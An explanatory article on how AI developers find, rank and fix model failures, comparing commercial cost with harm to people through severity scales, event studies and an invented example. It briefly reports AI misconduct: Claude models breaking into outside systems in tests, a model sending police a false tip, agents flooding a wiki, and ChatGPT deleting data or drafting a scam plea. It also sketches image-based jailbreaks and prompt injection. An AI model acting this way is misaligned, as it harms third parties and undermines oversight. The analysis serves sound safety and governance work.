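# How AI companies rank model failures when business cost and harm to people differ

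## How a model failure is found, ranked and fixed

Companies that sell AI models keep learning of faults in products that people already use. For example, a chatbot may misstate a drug dose, or a coding assistant may delete files its user wanted to keep. A *model failure* is any behaviour of an AI model, or of a product built on it, that its developer did not want or that harms someone, even if it suits the developer.

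No company can fix every model failure at once, so staff judge how serious each one is and decide whether to fix it now, later or never. This is called *triage*, a term from emergency medicine. A failure can be serious for the company, which may lose customers or face a lawsuit, or for the people it hurts, and the failure that would cost the company most is not always the one that hurts people most. How often do rankings by business cost and by harm to people differ, in which direction, and which harmful failures are left unfixed for longer as a result?

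### How failures come to light

Companies find many failures in their own tests before release. A *red team* runs some of these tests, attacking the product on purpose to see how it breaks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's red team, which had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team starts with a plausible harm and works backwards to ways of causing it. In one operation, a model that reads both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions across an image. Red teamers also play ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, though most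 safety research assumes an attacker.

After a model's release, companies can learn of failures in more ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, reports from employees, user complaints, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Lawsuits also reveal failures, as do *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders to report specified kinds of flaws.

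Complaints reveal only the failures that users notice and bother to report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to address this by using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations where the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Because the method depends on the user being unhappy, it will mostly miss failures that please the user and hurt somebody else.

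Companies can also discover failures months late. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff came across transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. That failure had gone unranked for about seven months because nobody knew of it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September.

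Outsiders sometimes tell the public about a model failure before the company does. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

### Triage, step by step

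A report first has to reach the right queue. OpenAI's policy on software vulnerabilities covers technical flaws that could compromise its systems or data. It excludes *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse) and *hallucinations* (false statements a model presents as fact), which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. Once a report is in the right queue, the steps are much the same as in ordinary software work.

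**Reproduce.** Someone tries to make the failure happen again, to learn whether the report is right and what sets the behaviour off.

Someone **scores the severity** of the failure, usually against a written scale. OpenAI has an internal incident plan for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Its public description of the plan doesn't give the severity levels or any deadline for a fix.

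**Set the priority.** Someone decides where the failure goes in the order of work.

**A particular team takes responsibility for the repair.** Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. The people who know most about a harm may therefore have little say over when it gets fixed.

The owner fixes the failure, reduces it by making it rarer or milder, accepts it, or defers it. Deferring means leaving a known failure unfixed for now, whether or not anyone states the decision, so a report that sits unopened for six months counts as deferred.

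People often confuse severity with priority. Severity is how bad a failure is. Priority is how soon to fix it, which also depends on how long the repair would take, whether users have a way round the problem, what else is in the queue, and whether a launch or a journalist's deadline is close. A misspelt company name on the home page has almost no severity, but someone will fix it within the hour. A model that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice has high severity, but if only retraining would fix it, the repair may wait for the next version. So a company can score harm honestly and still fix harmful failures last, because it weighs commercial considerations when it sets priorities.

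*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022), an early proposal for applying information security practices to AI, illustrates how the last step might work. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the operator may have to suspend self-driving across the fleet. Galinkin thinks Twitter's image-cropping tool, which showed a "male gaze" bias, could stay in service while staff looked for the cause. Galinkin acknowledges that the scheme assumes organisations want to find and remedy harms. Much of the dispute is about whether they do when the remedy is expensive and the harm costs them nothing.

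### Why a model failure is not an ordinary bug

Microsoft's red team finds both sorts of fault, so its cases make a fair comparison. In a video-processing service, the testers found an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems with a specially made video file. The cause was known, and the service's developers fixed the fault by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

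Bullwinkel and colleagues note that even when testers have the prompt that led to a seemingly harmful answer, they may not know how likely the model is to produce that answer again, why it did so, or whether the answer counts as harmful. Whether it is harmful can be a matter of opinion until someone writes a detailed policy.

Likelihood is hard to judge partly because a small number of attempts will usually miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who tries 50 times has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but a product that handles ten million such conversations a day will produce it about a thousand times daily. Fifty clean attempts rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 6 per cent. "Could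 not reproduce" is therefore a weak reason to close a report of a model failure, though it is a good reason to close many software reports. Repairs are hard to check for the same reason, because it takes about 30,000 clean attempts to show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

There is usually no faulty line of code to correct either, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training and from the instructions, filters and data sources around it. Galinkin suggests first asking what changed since the system last worked acceptably, then testing whether the previous version fails too, then changing components one at a time. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns in a guidebook on AI incidents that finding the cause can take weeks, and advises every operator to decide before launch what to do with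 the system in the meantime.

### The remedies

Developers have roughly five remedies. The times below are orders of magnitude and vary a good deal between companies.

| Remedy | What it changes | Speed and cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | The standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation | Hours; almost free | The model may follow the new text unevenly, or behave differently on unrelated requests |
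| Output filter | A separate program checks answers and blocks some | Days; a small cost on every answer | Blocks some harmless answers; users may find wording that gets past it |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model returns | Hours, if the old version is ready to run | Improvements disappear and old failures come back |
| Retraining | The model itself | Weeks or months; the most expensive | May create new failures, so testing starts again |
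| Withdrawn feature | Users lose the function | Hours; lost revenue | People who used it safely lose it too |

Companies often combine these fixes, for example by adding a filter this week and retraining the model for the next version. Even retraining seldom fixes a failure permanently. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that a repair can introduce new risks. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so, which means training can make the output harder to get but not impossible.

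The speed of a fix is therefore limited evidence of how high a priority the failure was. A company may fix a trivial failure in an afternoon by adding one sentence to the system prompt, but take months to fix a serious one, even if it makes that one a priority. A slow fix is evidence of low priority only if the company had a quick remedy and didn't use it.

### Two kinds of severity

*Commercial severity* is the loss a company can expect from a failure, through lost customers, bad press, lawsuits, fines or leaked secrets. *Harm severity* is the harm people can expect from it, based on how many people it affects, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Both are expected values, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance can score the same on either measure.

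Who gets hurt also matters. *Users* operate the product. They are often its customers too, but a hospital, for example, may buy a tool that its doctors use. A *third party* is someone harmed by the system who is neither user nor customer, such as a patient whose notes the doctor's tool garbles. Some harms fall on *society at large*, spread so widely that no single victim could bring a complaint. One example is election interference, which OpenAI places under "harmful manipulation", a category where it calls its own approach exploratory. Users can complain or cancel, but a third party has no subscription to cancel and may never learn that an AI system was involved.

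Two of the conversations in Sheahan's study show the difference, although Sheahan doesn't estimate the commercial cost of either. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro (a small program that automates a task) to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT guessed what the user meant. It supplied code that removed entire rows and offered no backup, and the user reported losing all of the data. In this case, the harm to the user and the harm to the business are similarly severe, because the user who lost the data might also stop using the product and has every reason to complain.

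In the other case, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote a polished plea anyway. If this was a scam, the victim was a third party and the user got the message they wanted, so the harm was well above the commercial cost. OpenAI's system flagged the conversation only because the pleas read as if the user were in distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If the user meant to mislead someone, OpenAI classes the case as human misuse rather than model misbehaviour, and may act against the account.

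A failure can also cost a company a lot while doing people little harm. One user was annoyed that ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue. That does almost no harm, but across millions of users it could lose a company a lot of business.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders could compare the two rankings directly by reading a company's triage log, a record of every known failure with its scores, priority, and dates of discovery and repair. As far as they can tell, no large AI developer publishes one.

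OpenAI has come nearest to describing this process publicly. In September 2026 it announced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unwanted model behaviour. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and reviewers then put it on one of three tracks. Publication is due in six business days if the case is ready, in twelve if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it is complex. These deadlines are for disclosure, not repair, and the six reports don't show how OpenAI ranks failures in the products it sells, because all of them came from unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is likewise a set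 of examples from tests and internal use.

Regulators see more than the public does. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the timeline, the harm and the root cause. These reports leave out anything the company judged less than serious. Companies also have an obvious reason not to publish more. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. A log of decisions to delay fixes would be even more awkward for the company.

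Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that corporate researchers increasingly focus on the stages before release and are giving less attention to problems such as bias in deployed models.

The available evidence is therefore indirect. Economic theory predicts when the two rankings should agree or reverse. Written severity scales and bug bounty prices show what companies tell others they value, and in interviews developers and testers describe their own choices. Some internal documents have become public from content moderation, the older business of deciding which posts a social network removes. For chatbots, there are cases with recorded dates for when a failure became known and when it was fixed, and studies of what happens when outsiders publish a flaw or set a deadline. *Incident databases*, public collections of reported harms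 and near misses, have the broadest coverage, but they draw mostly on news reports, so they usually miss failures that no journalist heard about.

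## Theory: when the two rankings agree and when they reverse

A company that ranks failures by business cost counts harm to other people only to the extent that it also hurts the business. Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. The usual example is a factory that dumps waste in a river and harms the people downstream. How far the two rankings differ depends mostly on how much each harm to people also hurts the company, and on what other losses the company could face.

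### A simple model

Harm severity, *H*, is a product of three things:

*H* = people exposed × probability that the failure hurts each one × harm per person hurt

Commercial severity, *C*, is a sum:

*C* = (pass-through × *H*) + embarrassment + direct loss

*Pass-through* is the share of the harm to others that comes back to the company as a cost, for example through compensation, fines, or injured customers who leave. *Embarrassment* is the business a company loses because a failure looks bad, however little it hurts anyone. *Direct loss* is damage to the company itself, such as a leaked trade secret. Direct loss can be negative, meaning that the failure makes money. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may harm some of them and also keep them subscribed.

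If embarrassment and direct loss are zero and pass-through is the same for every failure, the two rankings are identical. This is true even if pass-through is only 1 per cent, because multiplying every harm by the same number doesn't change their order. The company would probably spend too little on repairs, but it would fix the most harmful failures first.

Differences in pass-through can make the two rankings disagree. A failure that does ten times as much harm as another will still rank below it on business cost if its pass-through is less than a tenth as high. Embarrassment and direct loss can also reverse the order, more easily when pass-through is low, because harm then adds little to business cost. So the rankings agree when pass-through is high and similar across failures.

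### Four invented failures

The figures below are made up. They are in millions of dollars and cover one year.

| Failure | Who is hurt | Harm (*H*) | Commercial loss (*C*) | Rank by *H* | Rank by *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Embarrassing error in generated images | A few users, slightly | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| B. Leak of the model's proprietary reasoning, which rivals could copy | Nobody outside the company | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
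| C. Chatbot that feeds delusions | 200 users | 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D. Fraud with cloned voices | 10,000 people who don't use the product | 30 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |

The delusions could do $20 million of harm if two million people used the chatbot, one in 10,000 of them became deluded, and each case did $100,000 of harm. The fraud does $30 million of harm, with 10,000 people losing $3,000 each.

Say the company has enough staff to fix two failures this year. If it ranks them by commercial loss, it fixes the image error and the leak, which averts $0.05 million of the $50.05 million in harm. If it ranks them by harm, it fixes the fraud and the delusions, which averts $50 million. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Other numbers would give other results, so the example only shows that a reversal is possible and can leave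 most of the harm unprevented.

The fraud costs the company at most 1 per cent of the harm it does. The company would rank it above the leak only if this pass-through exceeded about 17 per cent (5 ÷ 30), and above the image error only if it exceeded about 67 per cent (20 ÷ 30). The delusions would need a pass-through of more than 25 per cent to rank above the leak, and even at 100 per cent they would only tie with the image error.

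A partial improvement can still help a lot. If pass-through were 30 per cent for both harmful failures, the company would fix the image error and the fraud, which would avert $30.05 million of harm.

### Some severe harms should wait

So far the example treats every repair as equally quick and certain, which is unrealistic. Suppose the image error takes an afternoon to fix, a tenth of a working week, and the fix is sure to work. Stopping the fraud takes 40 weeks and has an even chance of success. Someone who cared only about harm should still fix the images first, because delaying the fraud work by an afternoon adds about $29,000 in expected harm, while leaving the image error for 40 weeks adds about $38,000.

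The general rule, if harm accrues at a steady pace and one team does the repairs in turn, is to order them by

*H* × probability that the fix works ÷ time the fix takes

It can therefore be right to fix a mild failure before a severe one whose remedy is slow or doubtful. Side effects can also justify a delay. For example, a stricter fraud filter blocks more honest customers. Meta handled this trade-off among its advertisers by banning them only when its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. A threshold like that protects both honest advertisers and the company's revenue, so the motive is hard to determine.

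Deferring a fix therefore doesn't, on its own, show a company's motive. Better evidence would come from pairs of failures that do similar harm and need similar fixes, where one hurts customers and the other hurts outsiders. If a company kept fixing the customers' problem first, the difficulty of the repair couldn't explain that order.

### The trouble with measuring harm in dollars

Measuring harm in money makes a delusion comparable with a theft, but it has drawbacks. A psychotic episode has no market price, so somebody has to choose one. If they base it on lost earnings, an unemployed person's breakdown counts for less than a banker's. A total also hides how losses are distributed. Losing $3,000 annoys some people but can leave others without their rented home, and in the total, 10,000 such losses equal one loss of $30 million. Some people would also object that a company shouldn't trade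 a death against small inconveniences, however many there are.

These objections affect close calls more than the example above. The delusions would do less harm than the image error only if each case counted for less than $250, and the fraud only if it cost each victim less than $5. Staff could therefore disagree widely about the price of either harm and still agree that both rank above the image error. They would have more trouble agreeing on how to rank the delusions against the fraud, because doubling the price of a delusion reverses that order.

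### How much harm comes back in other industries

No study gives a pass-through rate for AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from research on what happens to a company's share price when the public learns that it has done something wrong. These *event studies* first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from about a year of trading, and then measure how far it departs from that pattern around the announcement:

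abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe the share's usual behaviour. Researchers then subtract fines and compensation from the fall in the company's value and treat the rest as the *reputational loss*, the future business that investors expect the company to lose.

For pollution, the reputational loss is close to zero. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, and concluded that companies are disciplined mainly by the law. According to a digest of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty figures for 148 of them. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation. When the researchers left out cases that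 the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the lost value, an amount they could not distinguish from zero.

The losses corresponded to the size of the eventual fine or damage award, and had no clear relation to the type of harm or the cost of the clean-up. So investors seem to have reacted to pollution roughly in proportion to the legal penalties. By contrast, Mirova cites earlier work in which lost reputation made up more than 90 per cent of the penalty for fraud against a company's own trading partners.

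The pollution sample is old and comes from one newspaper's coverage. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data. They found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average, even though customers now talk more about the environment, which might be expected to increase the penalty.

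If the law supplies the pass-through, the consistency of penalties matters as well as their average size. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier version of the research, could explain very little of the variation in penalties and called them "highly variable and unpredictable". A company facing such fines can't rely on its expected costs alone to rank its failures by harm, even if the fines are adequate on average.

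British financial regulation allows a more direct comparison between harm to customers and harm to outsiders. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, relied on an unusual practice of the regulators at the time, who disclosed nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors learned everything at once, whereas details of an American case might emerge over several years.

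Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement cases from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40, dropping cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was still unknown, or something else might have moved the share price. The percentages below are averages, as shares of each company's market value.

| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
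|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change left after fines and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% (not significant) |

In a typical customer case, a firm sold people unsuitable products. Abbey Life, then part of Lloyds, paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling mortgage endowments, savings policies meant to pay off a home loan. In one of the third-party cases, Royal Bank of Scotland paid a £750,000 fine for breaking money-laundering rules, but no compensation.

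Armour and colleagues argue that customers and investors who learn that a firm cheats people like them will demand better terms or go elsewhere, but have little reason to do so when the victims are strangers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and fines can't explain it, since they were larger on average for third-party wrongs. The researchers also checked whether investors were only reacting to the loss of profits from the misconduct, and found no sign of it. When they put the excluded cases back, making 80 in all, the average fall in the customer cases shrank to 1.32 per cent and the third-party figure stayed near zero.

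However, the third-party figure rests on only fourteen cases, and its margin of error includes a fall of about 2 per cent. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, where it's hard to say who was hurt or how badly. Investors may have reacted little because the offence did little harm, not because the harm fell on outsiders. Fines are a poor measure of harm, although the regulator presumably thought the offences were serious enough to warrant them.

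The pollution studies share this last problem. They measure what companies lost but not everything the victims lost, so they can't give the pass-through rate. They do suggest that customers can impose a cost on a company without help from the law, while outsiders mostly can't. In the invented example, that would put the fraud at the bottom of the company's list unless a court or regulator intervened.

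### What share prices show about AI failures

Several recent studies apply similar methods to AI. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is the broadest, an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced company value on average, and smaller firms lost proportionally more. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and then fairness failures.

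That order fits the British findings rather well. Customers notice when an AI service gets things wrong, while unfair treatment often falls on people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants. But the study ranks the failures by what shareholders lost, so it doesn't show that the harm ranking is reversed. The two rankings agree if the accuracy failures also did the most harm.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent at five US banks and financial firms that had AI incidents, about eight times the fall that followed harm to customers or investors in the British study. It also found a 0.13 per cent fall across the industry over three days. If losses as large as those at the five firms were typical, AI companies would have an overwhelming financial reason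 to prevent failures.

Five firms are too few to support a claim like that. If one firm fell by 85 per cent and the other four by 5 per cent, the average would also be 21 per cent, although the typical loss would be 5 per cent. With so few firms, we can't reliably separate the effect of the AI incident from the effects of the firm's size, its other troubles or the week's news. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had higher bankruptcy risk and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents might have caused that, or the firms might have been in trouble already, which would make their shares more likely to fall sharply on any bad news. The firms are also banks and other financial companies, and a company that sells AI models may face quite different losses.

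Investors may also price in the risk of a failure before one happens. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studied US share prices around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using the ratings that investors buy to judge how well firms handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Over roughly two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth of firms fell by 2.9 per cent relative to expectations, and shares in the best-rated fifth rose by about 1 per cent. The gap was larger among firms more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security were the most strongly linked to returns.

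In their model, a firm's chance of a costly AI incident is

*p* = *p*₀ + η*z*(1 − *s*)²

where *p*₀ is the background risk, *z* is how heavily the firm uses AI, *s* is how well it manages social risks (both on a scale from 0 to 1), and η is how strongly AI use raises the danger at a badly managed firm. Because the last term is squared, a firm that goes from the worst management to the middle of the scale removes three-quarters of the extra risk. Poor management reduces a firm's value twice: investors expect lower profits, and they demand a higher return for holding the shares.

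This is some of the best evidence that the market can reward prevention. But the model counts only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out harm that never leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales. Ceccarelli and Wang also excluded technology firms, to study companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. And among firms with high AI exposure, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated and bet against the best-rated gained about 55 per cent in 2023 and 2024. They attribute this to investors demanding higher returns for the extra risk. Another possibility is that investors overreacted in 2022 and later corrected themselves.

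Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found a more mixed result using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the news into four kinds of AI risk (misinformation, privacy and security, misuse, and socioeconomic harm) and tested whether shares that moved with each kind earned higher returns. Only misinformation showed this pattern reliably. Even that result may have little to do with harm, because the peaks in the misinformation series came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act.

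The two privacy studies test different things, so their results need not conflict. Ceccarelli and Wang measured how firms with different ratings reacted to particular shocks, while Shen looked for a risk premium, a lasting extra return for exposure to a type of news. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can spread out the risk that any one of them has a scandal, and so has no reason to demand extra return for it. Because the scandal can still cost that company a great deal, the absence of a risk premium is weak evidence of low pass-through.

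All these methods also depend on investors hearing about the risk, and companies don't always tell them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines this gap by matching 1,901 AI incidents to corporate disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when most of these incidents happened.

### Does long-run profit bring the rankings together?

A company's defenders could object that a sensible estimate of commercial loss already includes most of the harm to people, because a firm that lets its products hurt people will eventually lose its customers' trust and its best staff, and face regulation.

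*Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2002) gives the best-known version of the underlying idea. Jensen wants managers to consider everyone a firm affects, but to settle conflicts between them by choosing whatever maximises the firm's long-run value. This approach is attractive because it gives managers one goal. If staff must serve customers, employees, shareholders and the public with no rule for trading one off against another, they can justify almost any decision. An AI company that told its triage team to "balance" business cost and harm would have the same problem.

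Under a single goal, harmful failures rank first only if their costs reach the company. For that to happen, victims or regulators must be able to trace the harm to the product and make the company pay, and the payment must come soon enough for today's managers to care. Suppose the voice-fraud victims are entitled to full compensation for their $30 million, but only one in ten can prove which tool the fraudster used, and the payments come eight years later. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the expected cost to the company today is about $1.2 million. That is a pass-through of 4 per cent, so the fraud stays at the bottom of the list.

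Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its owners bear at most a tenth of the cost, even if the law holds the company liable for all of it.

On the externality view, long-run profit won't close the gap, and somebody has to charge the company for the harm. This view holds only if the victims have no dealings with the company that they could withdraw and the law leaves much of the harm unpaid. In a research summary for Seattle University, Wehrly states the standard remedy that the expected penalty for an illegal activity should equal its total cost to society. Where reputation supplies little of that penalty, the law has to supply more. Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs to third parties than for wrongs to customers or investors.

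The pollution and British finance studies support the externality view for harm to outsiders and a view closer to Jensen's for harm to customers. The balance between the two views may shift over time. Armour and colleagues found larger reputational losses after the financial crisis began in 2007, and Song and colleagues found that recent AI failures cost companies more than earlier ones did.

Voice-clone fraud meets hardly any of the conditions for the rankings to agree. The chatbot that feeds delusions is harder to classify. Its victims are users, so the British evidence suggests they should have some power over the company, but a deluded user may think the product is wonderful.

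## Written severity scales and the harms they leave out

Triage teams usually rate a failure on a written severity scale, and few estimate its expected harm in dollars. Several of these scales are public. A scale shows which harms the staff have an agreed way to rank, though not how the company ranked any particular failure. If a harm isn't on the scale, whoever reports it has to argue for its importance, while competing tickets already have a severity rating.

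### Two failures scored with CVSS

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns and manages. It gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. In version 3.1, the score has two parts:

*Impact* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

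*Exploitability* = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

A loss of confidentiality means that someone reads data they shouldn't, a loss of integrity that someone alters data, and a loss of availability that the service stops working. Each counts as 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The exploitability values are higher the easier the attack is. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, but it is 0 whenever the impact is 0. (A slightly different formula applies if the damage spreads beyond the flawed system.)

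Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes a customer service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. An attacker uses *prompt injection*, text that a model reads and obeys as if it were a legitimate instruction, and the chatbot hands over another customer's order details. Suppose the attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), no login (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85), and the leaked details are sensitive enough to count as a high loss of confidentiality:

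*Impact* = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1] = 3.595

*Exploitability* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

*Score* = 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5** (high)

Now take a chatbot that encourages a user to harm themselves. Nobody reads or alters any data without permission, and the service keeps running:

*Impact* = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 1 × 1] = 0

*Score* = **0.0** (none)

The score would still be zero if a thousand users had died. FIRST describes integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, so a determined scorer could record the harmful answer as a low loss of integrity. With the same exploitability, the score would then be 5.3. An invented film title would also score 5.3, so the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which failure to fix first.

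FIRST acknowledges this limit in its specification, stating that threats to life, monetary losses, the number of customers and public sentiment are outside the scope of CVSS and that organisations may weigh them separately. So CVSS measures neither harm severity nor commercial severity, though it tracks commercial severity better because leaked data and broken services tend to cost companies money. The score becomes a problem for triage when a team treats it as the whole ranking.

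Version 4.0 added a Safety metric, which lets a software supplier mark a flaw's effect on safety as "Present" or "Negligible". According to *Safety*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, "Present" covers everything that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 classes as marginal, critical or catastrophic. Those categories range from major injuries to multiple deaths, so a flaw that could seriously injure one person gets the same mark as one that could kill fifty.

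The supplier's mark doesn't change the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lets an organisation that uses the software enter a safety impact when it adjusts the score for its own circumstances, which can raise it. This helps a hospital with a hackable infusion pump. It does little for the self-harm case, because CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* defines the impact as predictable injury from someone exploiting a vulnerability, and the user in that case is only talking to the chatbot.

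### Scales that try to include people

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), also from CERT/CC, replaces the score with a decision tree. Analysts answer a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine which action to take. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* describes one question, which covers physical injury, environmental damage and financial loss. In the version used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, analysts rate the impact on public well-being as minimal, material or irreversible. The impact is material if it includes widespread psychological harm that would justify therapy, and irreversible if multiple deaths are likely.

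Microsoft (2023) extended its severity scale to AI so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in the same terms. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security risks, has been drafting an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for *agents*, AI systems that act on their own.

| Scale | Levels | What reaches the top | Chatbot that encourages self-harm |
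|---|---|---|---|
| SSVC, CISA's version | Track, Track*, Attend, Act | A flaw that attackers are already exploiting, with serious effects on the public or on essential services | Track |
| Microsoft, AI systems | Low, Moderate, Important, Critical | Theft of another user's data without any click by the victim; theft of a confidential model | No rating |
| OWASP AIVSS, version 0.5 | 0 to 10 | A severe technical flaw in a highly autonomous agent | 5.0 at most |

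The SSVC result is surprising because the tree includes a question about the harm at issue. An analyst would have to answer that no attacker is exploiting the flaw, that an attack couldn't be automated, and that the technical impact is partial. Those answers lead to "Track", which means fixing the flaw in the ordinary update cycle, even if the analyst has marked the effect on public well-being as irreversible. An analyst who stretched "exploitation" to cover users who have already been hurt would still reach only "Attend", one level below the highest, "Act".

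OWASP's version 0.5 averages the CVSS base score with a score from 0 to 10 for how agent-like the system is, then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 that depends on how far attackers are known to use the flaw. The self-harm chatbot has a CVSS score of 0, so even a fully autonomous one couldn't score above 5.0. An ordinary chatbot with three of the ten agent-like features would get (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5. Autonomy is worth measuring in an agent that can delete files or spend money, but it is a poor guide to how badly a conversation can hurt someone.

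Microsoft's severity scale covers the order-lookup attack but not the self-harm case. The attack would probably be rated Critical, the top level, because the attacker gets another user's data without the victim having to click on anything. Microsoft puts encouragement of self-harm on a separate list of "content-related issues", which it judges only to be in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". The same list includes hate speech, unfair treatment of particular groups, help with chemical weapons, and profanity. Microsoft does consider context, such as how detailed the model's answer was, and invites reports about harm to society, but its published scale doesn't rank encouragement of self-harm above profanity.

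The missing rating matters because Microsoft attaches promises to ratings. On its scale for online services, it undertakes always to prioritise Important and Critical issues. A content issue can't be either, so no equivalent undertaking covers it. (Inaccurate answers also typically earn no bounty in the programme for Microsoft's Copilot assistant.)

In one case, Microsoft's security ratings put the company's own secrets above those of its customers. Microsoft rates a flaw Critical if it lets an attacker copy a confidential model by studying its answers, but Important, one level lower, if it lets an attacker use the model's answers to reconstruct other users' confidential inputs. The first is mainly a loss to Microsoft and the second mainly a loss to its users. There may be technical reasons for the difference, since a copied model could help an attacker prepare other attacks.

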